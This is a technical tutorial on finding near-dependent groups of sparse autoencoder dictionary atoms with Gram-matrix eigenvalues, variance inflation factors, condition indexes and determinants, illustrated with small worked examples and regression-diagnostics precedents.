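# Finding near-dependent groups of dictionary features with Gram matrix eigenvalues, determinants and coherence

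## Feature directions, sparse codes and what near-dependence means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, often a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. An activation is a vector of d numbers that the model computes at some layer for each piece of its input. The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that people can read, monitor and edit the model through its directions. However, some small groups of directions are almost redundant because one member is nearly a weighted sum of the others. Several quantities from linear algebra can reveal such groups, and all of them are computed from a small table called the Gram matrix.

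### How a sparse autoencoder writes an activation

Single neurons make poor units of explanation, because many of them respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues therefore decomposed each activation x into directions:

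x ≈ b + z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m

Here b is a fixed offset. The atoms a_1 to a_m are the columns of the SAE's decoder, scaled to length 1. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a decoder column can grow without changing the sum if its coefficient shrinks to match, and the scaling removes this ambiguity. The coefficients z_1 to z_m form the code of the input, and most of them are zero. The atoms with non-zero coefficients are the support, and atoms in the support of the same input are co-active.

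In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes the code by subtracting the offset from x, multiplying by a weight matrix, adding a bias and replacing every negative result with zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to lower the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty keeps the code sparse. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. For example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

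The number of atoms m exceeds the dimension d because of superposition. If the network packs more features than dimensions into a layer, a dictionary with only d atoms cannot give each feature its own atom. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons. An overcomplete dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions gives 768 equations for the 4,096 unknowns in the code, and these generally have infinitely many solutions. Requiring the code to be sparse can single one out, but whether it does depends on how the atoms lie relative to one another.

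### Dependence, near-dependence and the Gram matrix

A group of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. At least one member is then an exact combination of the others. A d-dimensional space has at most d independent directions, so any d + 1 atoms are dependent. In the dictionary of Nelson and colleagues, this holds for any 769 atoms, and the full set of 4,096 satisfies at least 3,328 independent relations. These relations follow from the number of atoms and dimensions alone, so we can't learn anything about the model from them. Smaller groups, such as three or twenty atoms, don't have to be dependent. Twenty directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions would almost certainly be close to orthogonal.

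Small groups also matter because each code uses few atoms. If two different codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, produce the same reconstruction, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. With k = 40, two codes can therefore produce the same reconstruction only if there is a dependence among 80 or fewer atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the guarantee from classical sparse coding that if the smallest dependent set in the dictionary has more than 2k atoms, no two different codes with k non-zero coefficients produce the same reconstruction.

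Exact dependence is too brittle a test for a trained dictionary, because a change in the last decimal place of one atom can destroy it while leaving the practical ambiguity unchanged. Near-dependence is more useful. A group of atoms is near-dependent if some weighted sum of them, with squared weights adding up to 1, has a length close to zero. Without the condition on the weights, any sum could be made short by shrinking them. Near-dependence is a matter of degree, with no natural threshold.

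All the information needed to check this sits in the group's Gram matrix. For a group S of n atoms, let D_S be the matrix with these atoms as columns. The Gram matrix is

G_S = D_S^T D_S,

an n × n table of the inner products between members. Because atoms have length 1, each entry is the cosine of the angle between two of them, and the diagonal is 1. For weights c_1 to c_n, the squared length of the weighted sum is

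c^T G_S c = (c_1² + … + c_n²) + 2 × (the sum of c_i c_j cos(a_i, a_j) over all pairs).

When the squared weights add up to 1, the first bracket is 1, so the group is near-dependent exactly when some choice of weights makes the pair terms sum to nearly −1. The Gram matrix for a group of five features has 25 entries whether the activation space has 768 dimensions or 10,000, and rotating the space doesn't change them.

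The Gram matrix describes decoder directions but not encoder weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes inner products between decoder columns from inner products of encoder weights with decoder columns. The first describe the dictionary's geometry, and the second describe cross-talk, the extent to which one feature's direction activates another feature's coefficient. The two sets of products can have quite different patterns. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that redundancy should be looked for among decoder directions. An atom's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Two atoms with the same encoder weights would always fire together, so one atom could replace both with a lower sparsity penalty. The usual training objective doesn't directly penalize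 two atoms for having similar decoder directions.

A Gram matrix may therefore show near-dependence among atoms that rarely fire together. Zhang and Wang describe two such atoms from a dictionary of about 65,000 for Pythia-160M, one that fires on definite articles and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74 and their encoder cosine is 0.21. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) warns that dead atoms, which never fire, still have directions and so affect any measure that uses the decoder alone. However, such measures need neither activations nor model weights, and in that paper they took seconds per dictionary.

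### Why pairwise cosines are not enough

The cosine alone determines whether two atoms are near-dependent. They are near-duplicates if it is close to 1 and near-opposites if it is close to −1. Nelson and colleagues note that near-opposites are common in trained dictionaries, because most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so representing the opposite direction takes a second atom. Listing pairs with a high cosine is therefore a natural way to look for redundancy. Zhang and Wang did this with a threshold of 0.7 and checked their results at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

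Checking atoms in pairs can miss near-dependence among three or more of them. Statisticians know this problem from regression, where the predictors correspond to the atoms. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* gives an example from blood analysis in which the predictors are exactly dependent although every pairwise correlation is below 1. Three small constructions show the same thing for atoms.

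**Example A** has three atoms. The atoms a_1 and a_2 are orthogonal, and a_3 is 0.7036 times a_1, plus 0.7036 times a_2, plus 0.1 of a new direction orthogonal to both. Its Gram matrix is

```
 1       0       0.7036
 0       1       0.7036
 0.7036  0.7036  1
```

This group is very nearly dependent, since subtracting 0.7036 a_1 and 0.7036 a_2 from a_3 leaves a vector of length 0.1. But its largest cosine is 0.70 (about 45 degrees), so a search for near-duplicates at 0.9 misses it. A search at 0.7 would just catch it, but only as two unremarkable pairs, which wouldn't show that a_1 and a_2 together account for almost all of a_3. Lowering the threshold further does not solve the problem. If a_3 were an equal mixture of nine orthogonal atoms instead of two, with the same 0.1 left over, no cosine in the group would exceed 0.34.

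**Example B** has five atoms, and every pair has a cosine of −0.24:

```
 1     -0.24  -0.24  -0.24  -0.24
-0.24   1     -0.24  -0.24  -0.24
-0.24  -0.24   1     -0.24  -0.24
-0.24  -0.24  -0.24   1     -0.24
-0.24  -0.24  -0.24  -0.24   1
```

**Example B'** also has five atoms, with every cosine at +0.24:

```
 1      0.24   0.24   0.24   0.24
 0.24   1      0.24   0.24   0.24
 0.24   0.24   1      0.24   0.24
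 0.24   0.24   0.24   1      0.24
 0.24   0.24   0.24   0.24   1
```

B is close to dependent, though less so than A, and B' is far from dependent. In B every pair of atoms has cosine −0.24, so a sum of all five with equal weights mostly cancels. At −0.25 it would cancel completely. In B' every pair has cosine 0.24, so the equally weighted sum is long, and no other choice of weights brings the sum close to zero. All twenty off-diagonal Gram entries have absolute value 0.24 in both groups, so the size of the cosines alone cannot distinguish them.

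The difference between B and B' comes from the pattern of signs across the whole table of cosines, which a list of pairs does not reveal. The sign of any single cosine means little, because flipping an atom along with its weight leaves the sum unchanged. But flipping an atom changes the sign of all its cosines at once, and no series of flips turns B into B'.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller example similar to example B: three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Three directions in a plane cannot be spread further apart than this, and their sum is exactly zero. If only one of the three features is active, a simple decoder recovers it perfectly. If all three are active with equal strength, the activation is the zero vector, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Wide angles between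 atoms therefore do not guarantee that their coefficients can be recovered, because recovery also depends on which atoms are active together.

### What a user stands to lose

An SAE's encoder always returns one code, so its output doesn't show when a different code would have reconstructed the activation almost as well, as happens with a near-dependent group. For an activation equal to a_3 in example A, the code that uses only a_3 has no error, while the code that leaves out a_3 and gives a_1 and a_2 a coefficient of 0.7036 each has a squared error of 0.01. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so a difference of 0.01 would be easy to miss.

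Suppose a_1 has the label "French text", a_2 "legal text" and a_3 "French law". The encoder may represent a French statute with either a_3 or the pair a_1 and a_2. A user who monitors a_1 to find French text will miss the statutes encoded with a_3, and switching a_1 off won't affect them. Both problems can occur even when the label describes a_1 correctly and the intervention does switch it off, because the activation hardly constrains which of the two codes the encoder uses.

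Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the dictionary is fixed and known. Their construction puts four atoms in one plane. Two of them, p and q, are orthogonal. The other two, r and s, are mixtures, for instance p + 0.5q and 0.5p + q, each scaled to length 1. Either pair spans the plane, so every activation in it has one code on p and q and another on r and s. The activation p + q, for example, has coefficients of 1 and 1 on p and q, or 0.745 and 0.745 on r and s. Both codes use two atoms with positive coefficients, but they have no atom in common. So for any encoder on this dictionary, there is a second one with the same guaranteed accuracy that gives a different support on some inputs. Getting the same atoms back after retraining an SAE therefore does not prove that the codes are stable. The theorem establishes that such dictionaries exist, but how often training produces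 them is an empirical question.

Interventions can go wrong more dramatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct data that vary along a single direction v. One construction combines two atoms that lie at an angle θ on either side of v. At 80 degrees, the atoms are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.94, and each needs a coefficient of 2.9 to reconstruct an activation of length 1. Removing both atoms gives a squared error of 1, which is the whole signal. Removing just one gives an error of 8.3, because nothing cancels the other atom's large sideways component. A researcher who measured importance by deleting one atom at a time would therefore rate each atom far above the signal that the two jointly encode.

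The same paper shows that chance can determine which atoms an SAE learns. Two SAEs can both reconstruct the data perfectly while every active atom of one is nearly orthogonal to every active atom of the other, so two researchers could label entirely different directions for the same one-dimensional signal. An SAE with v in its dictionary would need only one atom for each positive activation, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients would favour it. TopK training would not favour it over an SAE that reconstructs the data equally well with up to k atoms.

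## Eigenvalues of a group's Gram matrix and the distance of one feature from the rest

The smallest eigenvalue of G_S measures how close a group comes to dependence. It is the smallest value that c^T G_S c can take for weights c whose squares add up to 1. The inverse of G_S gives the distance of each atom from the span of the others, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

### The shortest combination

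An eigenvector of G_S is a list of n weights v that multiplication by G_S only rescales, so that G_S v = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Because G_S is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors v_1 to v_n that have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Number them so that λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue and λ_n the smallest. Any c is a mixture t_1 v_1 + … + t_n v_n, and if the squared weights in c add up to 1, so do the squares of t_1 to t_n. The squared length of the combination is then

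|D_S c|² = c^T D_S^T D_S c = c^T G_S c = λ_1 t_1² + … + λ_n t_n².

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is at least λ_n, and it equals λ_n when c = v_n. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore the squared length of the shortest combination, and its eigenvector gives the weights of that combination. Every eigenvalue is a squared length, so none can be negative, and an eigenvalue of zero means the features are exactly dependent.

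In Example A, a_3 is nearly a mixture of a_1 and a_2, and the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0.005, 1 and 1.995. The eigenvector for 0.005 is (0.5, 0.5, −0.707), and combining the features with these weights gives a vector of length 0.07. This is almost the same relation as a_3 − 0.7036 a_1 − 0.7036 a_2, which has length 0.1. The lengths differ because the squared weights add up to 1 in the eigenvector and 1.99 in the second expression.

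In example B, where every cosine is −0.24, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.04 and the other four are 1.24. The shortest combination gives all five atoms a weight of 0.447 and has length 0.2. In B', where every cosine is +0.24, the same weights give the longest combination, with eigenvalue 1.96, and the other four eigenvalues are 0.76, so the smallest eigenvalue distinguishes B' from B.

The signs in the eigenvector also matter, because most SAEs allow only positive coefficients. In A the signs are mixed, so an encoder can swap some of a_3 for some of a_1 and a_2 with little effect on the reconstruction. In B all the signs agree, so raising all five coefficients together changes the reconstruction little because the atoms cancel.

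The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is n for the Gram matrix of n unit atoms. Their average is therefore 1, and the smallest is at most 1, with equality only if all the atoms are orthogonal. If one eigenvalue is well above 1, at least one other must be below 1, but not necessarily close to zero. With two atoms, if the largest eigenvalue is 1.96, the other is 0.04. In B', which has five atoms, the largest eigenvalue is also 1.96, but the other four are each 0.76.

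The condition number, λ_1/λ_n, adds information about relative error. When someone solves for the coefficients of an activation that is a combination of the group's atoms, a 1% error in the activation can change the coefficients by up to √(λ_1/λ_n) percent, which is 20% in A, 5.6% in B and 1.6% in B'. For absolute error, the smallest eigenvalue is enough. *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (Chaudhry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives the conversion factor for a system of linear equations as the reciprocal of the smallest positive singular value. The singular values of D_S are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G_S, so the factor is 1/√λ_n, and an error of length 0.01 can move the coefficients in A by 0.14. For small groups of unit atoms, the condition number and the smallest eigenvalue mostly agree, because λ_1 lies between 1 and n.

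Some authors compute the condition number from the eigenvalues of G_S, which gives 398 for A, and others from the singular values of D_S, which gives 20. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the convention is stated. In *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity* (1974), Belsley and Klema take the singular values directly from the data matrix, because forming the products of its columns squares the condition number and magnifies rounding errors. They also argue that whether a singular value counts as zero should depend on how precisely the data are known. For an SAE stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding moves a unit atom by roughly 0.0015, so an eigenvalue below about 0.000002 is indistinguishable from zero.

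### What adding an atom does

Adding an atom to a group never raises the smallest eigenvalue. Every combination of the old atoms is also a combination of the larger group, with weight zero on the new atom, so the minimum is taken over a larger set. By the same argument, adding an atom never lowers the largest eigenvalue. More generally, by the interlacing theorem, each eigenvalue of the smaller group lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues of the larger one. Cai, Jiang and Li (2019), in *Asymptotic Analysis for Extreme Eigenvalues of Principal Minors of Random Matrices*, use this theorem to extend results about groups of exactly a given size to all groups up to that size.

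The smallest eigenvalue falls as atoms are added to B, from 0.76 for two atoms to 0.52 for three, 0.28 for four and 0.04 for all five. A sixth atom cannot have a cosine of −0.24 to each of the others, because the smallest eigenvalue would then be negative (−0.2).

Interlacing implies that if three atoms are near-dependent, so is every larger group that contains them, so a list of near-dependent groups can include groups with unrelated atoms. For example, adding an orthogonal atom to A leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 0.005, and you can't tell from that eigenvalue alone that the fourth atom is unrelated. You can tell from the eigenvector, because the fourth atom has weight zero. In a trained dictionary the weight will be small rather than exactly zero, and a direct check is to remove the atom and recompute the smallest eigenvalue. Removing an unrelated atom hardly changes it, while removing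 a_1 from A raises it from 0.005 to 0.30.

### The distance of one atom from the rest

The smallest eigenvalue describes the group as a whole, but a user who relies on one atom a_i, for example to monitor a concept, needs to know how much of it the others can reproduce. The residual distance r_i is the length of what remains of a_i after subtracting its best approximation by the other atoms. This remainder is the shortest combination of the group's atoms in which a_i has weight 1.

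The task is therefore to minimize c^T G_S c subject to c_i = 1. At the minimum, a slight change in any of the other weights makes no difference to first order, so every entry of G_S c except the i-th must be zero. Write this as G_S c = μe_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and μ is a number still to be found. If the atoms are independent, G_S has an inverse and c = μ G_S^-1 e_i. The i-th entry of this vector is μ(G_S^-1)_ii, which has to equal 1, so μ = 1/(G_S^-1)_ii. The squared length of the combination is c^T G_S c = μc_i = μ, and therefore

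r_i² = 1 / (G_S^-1)_ii.

Inverting the Gram matrix once gives the residual distances of all n atoms. Dividing the i-th column of the inverse by its diagonal entry and reversing the signs of the other entries gives the weights on the other atoms in the best approximation of atom i. The Gram determinant is the product of the squared distances from each atom to the span of the atoms before it.

The same quantity is familiar from regression. Treat the d coordinates of a_i as d observations of a variable, and predict them from the coordinates of the other atoms. The total sum of squares is 1 and the unexplained part is r_i², so the explained share R² is 1 − r_i². O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, calls 1 − R² the tolerance and defines the variance inflation factor (VIF) as its reciprocal:

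VIF_i = 1 / (1 − R_i²) = 1 / r_i² = (G_S^-1)_ii.

The regression must not include an intercept, although statistical software usually adds one. An intercept has the same effect as subtracting each atom's mean coordinate from all of its coordinates, so the result would change if the activation space were rotated.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is named for its effect on estimated coefficients. Suppose the active atoms are known and the activation contains independent noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The least-squares coefficient on a_i then has variance σ² × VIF_i, compared with σ² if a_i were orthogonal to the rest. In A, the factors are 50.5 for a_1 and a_2 and 100 for a_3. They are 5.6 for every atom in B and 1.15 for every atom in B'.

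| | A | B | B' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.995 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| Condition number of G_S | 398 | 31 | 2.6 |
| Residual distances | 0.14, 0.14, 0.10 | 0.42 each | 0.93 each |
| Variance inflation factors | 50.5, 50.5, 100 | 5.6 each | 1.15 each |

A large factor also makes encoding harder. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* defines an ideal linear encoder for each support, which returns the least-squares code on the active atoms. Its weight vector for a_i points along the part of a_i that the other active atoms cannot reproduce, and has length 1/r_i. For a_3 in A, this vector is ten times as long as the atom, so the encoder amplifies noise in this direction tenfold. The ideal weights also change with the support, whereas an SAE applies the same encoder weights to every input.

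### How the eigenvalues and the distances fit together

Friendly and Kwan, in *Where's Waldo?*, an article on how to display such diagnostics, give the formula that connects the two sets of numbers:

VIF_i = v_i1²/λ_1 + v_i2²/λ_2 + … + v_in²/λ_n,

where v_ik is the weight of atom i in the k-th eigenvector. A small eigenvalue inflates the variance of an atom only if the atom has a substantial weight in its eigenvector. For a_3 in A, the smallest eigenvalue contributes 0.5/0.005, or almost exactly 100, and the other two together contribute 0.25.

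The formula also puts bounds on the residual distance:

λ_n ≤ r_i² ≤ λ_n / v_in².

The upper bound holds because dividing the shortest combination by the weight of a_i gives a combination in which a_i has weight 1, and this cannot be shorter than the residual. In B each atom has a squared weight of 0.2, so r_i² is at most 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. Its actual value is 0.18. B has quite a small eigenvalue but only modest inflation factors because its five atoms share the dependence equally, and none of them is close to the span of the other four.

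Checking atoms one at a time can therefore miss a dependence that involves many of them. In the earlier example of an equal mixture of several orthogonal atoms with a remainder of length 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.005 and the mixture's inflation factor is 100, however many components there are. But each component's factor is 50.5 when there are two components, 12 when there are nine, and only 2 when there are 99, which would not look unusual on its own. It is safer to compute all the factors in a group and look at the largest, together with the smallest eigenvalue.

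### Finding the members of a dependence

An atom's inflation factor shows whether it is involved in some near-dependence, but not which other atoms are involved with it. Friendly and Kwan illustrate the problem with data on 406 cars, using six measurements to predict fuel consumption. The inflation factors are 20.2 for engine size, 10.9 for weight, 10.7 for number of cylinders and 9.7 for horsepower. These four measurements could form one near-dependence or two separate ones.

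David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch proposed a way to tell in their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*. It uses two quantities for each eigenvalue λ_k. The condition index is √(λ_1/λ_k), which is large when λ_k is small compared with the largest eigenvalue. The variance-decomposition proportion is the share of an atom's inflation factor that comes from λ_k:

p_ik = (v_ik² / λ_k) / VIF_i.

Each atom's proportions add up to 1. The procedure is to pick out the large condition indexes and, for each one, list the members whose proportion is high. Hendrickx reports in *colldiag*, the documentation of a program that computes these tables, that Belsley and co-authors count 50% or more as high.

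In the car data, the component with the largest condition index, 11.0, accounts for 98% of the variance of the engine-size coefficient and 56% of the variance of the cylinder coefficient. The component with the next largest index, 8.4, accounts for 71% of the variance for weight, 66% for horsepower and 49% for acceleration. So there are two relations. Large engines have more cylinders, and heavy cars have more horsepower. Acceleration is also part of the second relation, but its inflation factor is only 2.7, so a list of variables with high inflation factors would have left it out.

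In A, the index for the smallest eigenvalue is 20, with proportions of 99% for a_1 and a_2 and almost 100% for a_3, so all three atoms clearly belong to one dependence. In B, every atom has a proportion of 89% at an index of 5.6.

A high proportion is a sign of near-dependence only when the index is also large. Belsley and Klema give the example of orthogonal columns, where each coefficient gets 100% of its variance from its own singular value even though there is no near-dependence. They therefore require high proportions for at least two coefficients, but they show that this is still not enough without a large index. In their example, a matrix has five columns, the fifth is exactly twice the fourth, and both are orthogonal to the first three. A singular value of practically zero accounts for all of the variance of the last two coefficients. But another singular value, which is not small,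 accounts for 97% to 98% of the variance of each of the first three. Those three variances are less than 0.01σ², compared with more than 10^23 σ² for the other two.

The example also shows that a dependence can leave other coefficients well determined, as it does for the first three columns, which are orthogonal to the faulty pair. Belsley and Klema note that this protection weakens gradually as columns become less orthogonal to the pair. In an SAE, a near-dependent pair among 40 active atoms therefore mainly affects the atoms with substantial weights in the short combination, and the rest of the code can still be reliable.

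### What the statistical thresholds are worth

Textbooks often treat an inflation factor above 10, or even above 4, as a sign of serious collinearity. For condition indexes, Friendly and Kwan cite a convention from Belsley that treats values from 10 to 30 as a reason for caution, values over 30 as a sign of trouble and values over 100 as a potential disaster. By these standards, A has very high inflation factors, but its condition index is only in the caution range. B's inflation factors and condition index are all about 5.6, so it exceeds only the inflation factor limit of 4, even though its five atoms nearly cancel.

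O'Brien objects to fixed thresholds for the inflation factor because a coefficient's precision also depends on other things, including the amount of noise and the sample size. In one of O'Brien's comparisons, a regression on 100 cases has an inflation factor of 1.25 and explains 40% of the variance, while another on 1,585 cases has a factor of 40 and explains 95%. The coefficient is much better determined in the second, where its t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 7.35, compared with 3.00 in the first. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) finds no valid logical basis for assuming that a factor below a threshold rules out false positives caused by collinearity.

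Both objections also apply to dictionaries. A low factor within a small group does not rule out a high one in the full support, because other atoms may be active on the same input. Including them cannot increase the distance from a_i to the span of the rest, so the factor within the group is a lower bound on the factor in the full support. How much a high factor matters depends on the noise and the size of the coefficients.

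A rough calculation suggests what the threshold for the inflation factor might be for the TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues. If its squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1 behaved like noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the noise in each dimension would have a standard deviation of 0.015. With 40 active atoms that are roughly orthogonal and equally strong, each coefficient would be about 0.16. An inflation factor of 10 would then give a standard error of 0.05, which is tolerable. A factor of 100, as for a_3 in A, would give 0.15, about as large as the coefficient itself. Real reconstruction errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the calculation assumes the support is known, so the threshold could easily be off by a large factor in either direction. It is still better justified than a threshold of 10, which came from a different kind of data.

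One could also calibrate the measures on the dictionary itself. *Multicollinearity*, an economics paper that develops the diagnostics of Belsley and Klema, did this for regression by building near-dependences into data matrices and bringing them closer to exact in steps. For an SAE, one could replace one atom with a mixture of a few others plus a remainder of known length r. If the components are orthogonal, the mixture's inflation factor should be 1/r² and the smallest eigenvalue about r²/2. With real atoms, deviations from these values would show how much the geometry of the other atoms affects the measures.

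### When two eigenvalues are close to zero

The eigenvector reliably identifies the members of a dependence only if its eigenvalue is well separated from the others. If we take two copies of A that are orthogonal to each other, a_3 is nearly a mixture of a_1 and a_2, a_6 is nearly a mixture of a_4 and a_5, and the eigenvalue 0.005 occurs twice. In one possible pair of eigenvectors, the first has weights only on the first three atoms and the second only on the last three. But any rotation of this pair is equally valid, including one in which both eigenvectors have weights on all six atoms.

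In practice two eigenvalues are almost never exactly equal, so the software returns one definite answer, but that answer can depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a_3 and a_6 have a cosine of 0.001 instead of 0. The two smallest eigenvalues become 0.0045 and 0.0055, and the eigenvector for the smaller one is close to

(0.35, 0.35, −0.50, −0.35, −0.35, 0.50).

It looks like a single dependence among six atoms, although the two triples are almost unrelated. The variance proportions are also misleading. All six atoms have proportions of about 54% or 55% at the smallest eigenvalue and about 45% at the next, so applying the 50% rule would identify one dependence among all six and miss the second.

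Quantities that don't depend on the choice of eigenvectors remain stable. In each triple, the inflation factors stay close to 50.5, 50.5 and 100. An atom's proportions over both small eigenvalues sum to at least 99%, which correctly shows that the atom is involved in at least one dependence. The number of small eigenvalues shows how many dependences there are.

To separate them, Belsley and Klema rewrite the relations in a reduced form, which expresses as many columns as there are small singular values in terms of the remaining columns. Choosing a_3 and a_6 gives a_3 ≈ 0.71 a_1 + 0.71 a_2 and a_6 ≈ 0.71 a_4 + 0.71 a_5, with weights close to zero everywhere else. Rotating the two eigenvectors does not change these equations. Choosing a_1 and a_2 instead fails, because both appear only in the first relation, and one relation cannot determine two columns. To decide which small weights are really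 zero, Belsley and Klema propose treating a weight as zero if a change in the data within their known precision could make it so.

### Small eigenvalues by chance

Large groups have small eigenvalues even if their atoms are unrelated. For a matrix with d rows and n columns of independent random entries with variance 1, the smallest singular value is about √d − √n, according to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010). The columns have length close to √d. Dividing by √d turns them into approximately unit atoms, and squaring gives

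λ_n ≈ (1 − √(n/d))².

In 768 dimensions, this is about 0.85 for 5 atoms, 0.70 for 20, 0.46 for 80 and 0.14 for 300. It reaches zero at 768 atoms. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) gives a version for finite matrices with √(n − 1) in place of √n, which makes little difference unless n is close to d.

A smallest eigenvalue of 0.46 would therefore be unusually low for five atoms but ordinary for 80. The value of 0.04 in B is far below the 0.85 expected by chance. The atoms in B' are related, but harmlessly. Their cosines are 0.24, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.04, so the smallest eigenvalue of B', 0.76, is also somewhat below 0.85.

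Inflation factors depend much less on the size of the group than the smallest eigenvalue does. The squared distance of a random unit vector from the span of n − 1 others averages 1 − (n − 1)/d. For 80 atoms in 768 dimensions that is 0.90, which corresponds to an inflation factor of about 1.1, although the smallest eigenvalue is only 0.46. The short combination spreads its weight over all 80 atoms, so it gives little information about any one of them. For groups as large as a full support, an inflation factor of 10 is therefore much stronger evidence of a real relation than a smallest eigenvalue of 0.4.

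The estimate applies to a group that someone picked without looking at the atoms. Searching a dictionary for its worst group is different, because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms contains about 10^16 groups of five, and the most extreme of them will look unusual by luck alone. Cai and colleagues study this minimum for columns of independent Gaussian entries. In the notation used here, with m atoms in the dictionary, the smallest eigenvalue over all groups of size n is approximately

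1 − 2√(n ln m / d).

For n = 5, m = 4,096 and d = 768, this gives 0.53, compared with 0.85 for a single random group. The paper's random columns vary slightly in length, but atoms all have the same length, which fixes the diagonal of their Gram matrix. A companion result in the same paper, for random symmetric matrices, suggests replacing n by n − 1 when the diagonal is fixed, which gives 0.58. With either value, B would stand out even if it had been found by an exhaustive search, but a group with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.6 would not.

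The formula holds only for very small groups. With these dimensions it gives negative values for groups of 24 or more atoms, which is impossible for an eigenvalue of a Gram matrix, so it cannot serve as a baseline for a group of 80. Assuming Gaussian entries is less of a restriction, since *Extreme eigenvalues of principal minors of random matrix with moment conditions* (2023) extends the analysis to other distributions with a finite fourth moment.

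A more serious objection is that trained atoms may not spread over the whole activation space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAE features that reappear when training is repeated with features that do not, and finds that some sets are close to full rank while others occupy far fewer dimensions. If 80 atoms were random directions within a 200-dimensional subspace, their smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.14, compared with 0.46 for random directions in all 768 dimensions. Using 0.46 as the baseline would suggest a specific dependence among these atoms, even though any 80 random directions in the same subspace would give a similar value.

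The baseline should therefore come from the dictionary under study. That paper compares feature sets of different sizes by drawing 50 random subsamples of equal size and averaging their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set occupies. One can apply the same approach to the smallest eigenvalue by drawing many random groups of n atoms from the dictionary, or from the part that contains the suspicious group, and counting how often their smallest eigenvalue is as low as that group's.

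## Determinants and the volume a group spans

The smallest eigenvalue describes only the shortest combination of a group's atoms. The Gram determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, det G_S = λ_1 λ_2 … λ_n, and equals the square of the volume that the atoms span. It is 1 for orthogonal atoms and 0 for exactly dependent ones. Statisticians have used it to test for collinearity since the 1960s, and machine learning researchers use it to pick varied sets of items. A large determinant rules out near-dependence, but a small one may only mean that the group has many atoms.

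### Building the volume one atom at a time

Two atoms span a parallelogram and three span a slanted box. The general shape is a parallelotope, which contains every weighted sum of the atoms with weights between 0 and 1. Its volume is base times height. The base is the parallelotope on the first n − 1 atoms, and the height h_n is the distance from the last atom to their span. Applying the same rule to the base, and then to the base of the base, gives

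volume = h_1 h_2 … h_n,

where h_i is the distance from a_i to the span of the atoms before it, and h_1 = 1.

To connect this with the Gram matrix, let q_i be the unit vector along the part of a_i that the earlier atoms cannot reproduce. The vectors q_1 to q_n are orthogonal, and a_i is a combination of q_1 to q_i with weight h_i on q_i. In matrix form this is the QR factorization, D_S = QR, where Q has the columns q_1 to q_n and R is an upper triangular matrix with h_1 to h_n on its diagonal. Since Q^T Q is the identity,

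G_S = R^T Q^T Q R = R^T R.

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so det G_S = h_1² h_2² … h_n², the squared volume. Cholesky factorization also computes R directly from G_S.

In example A, a_1 and a_2 are orthogonal and a_3 lies 0.1 from their span, so the heights are 1, 1 and 0.1 and the determinant is 0.01. The eigenvalues give the same result, 0.005 × 1 × 1.995. The five atoms of B have cosines of −0.24 and those of B' have cosines of +0.24:

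| Atoms so far | Squared height of the newest, B | Determinant, B | Squared height of the newest, B' | Determinant, B' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.907 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.883 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.866 | 0.654 |

Each row follows from the one above by the rule

det(S + i) = det(S) × (squared distance from a_i to the span of S).

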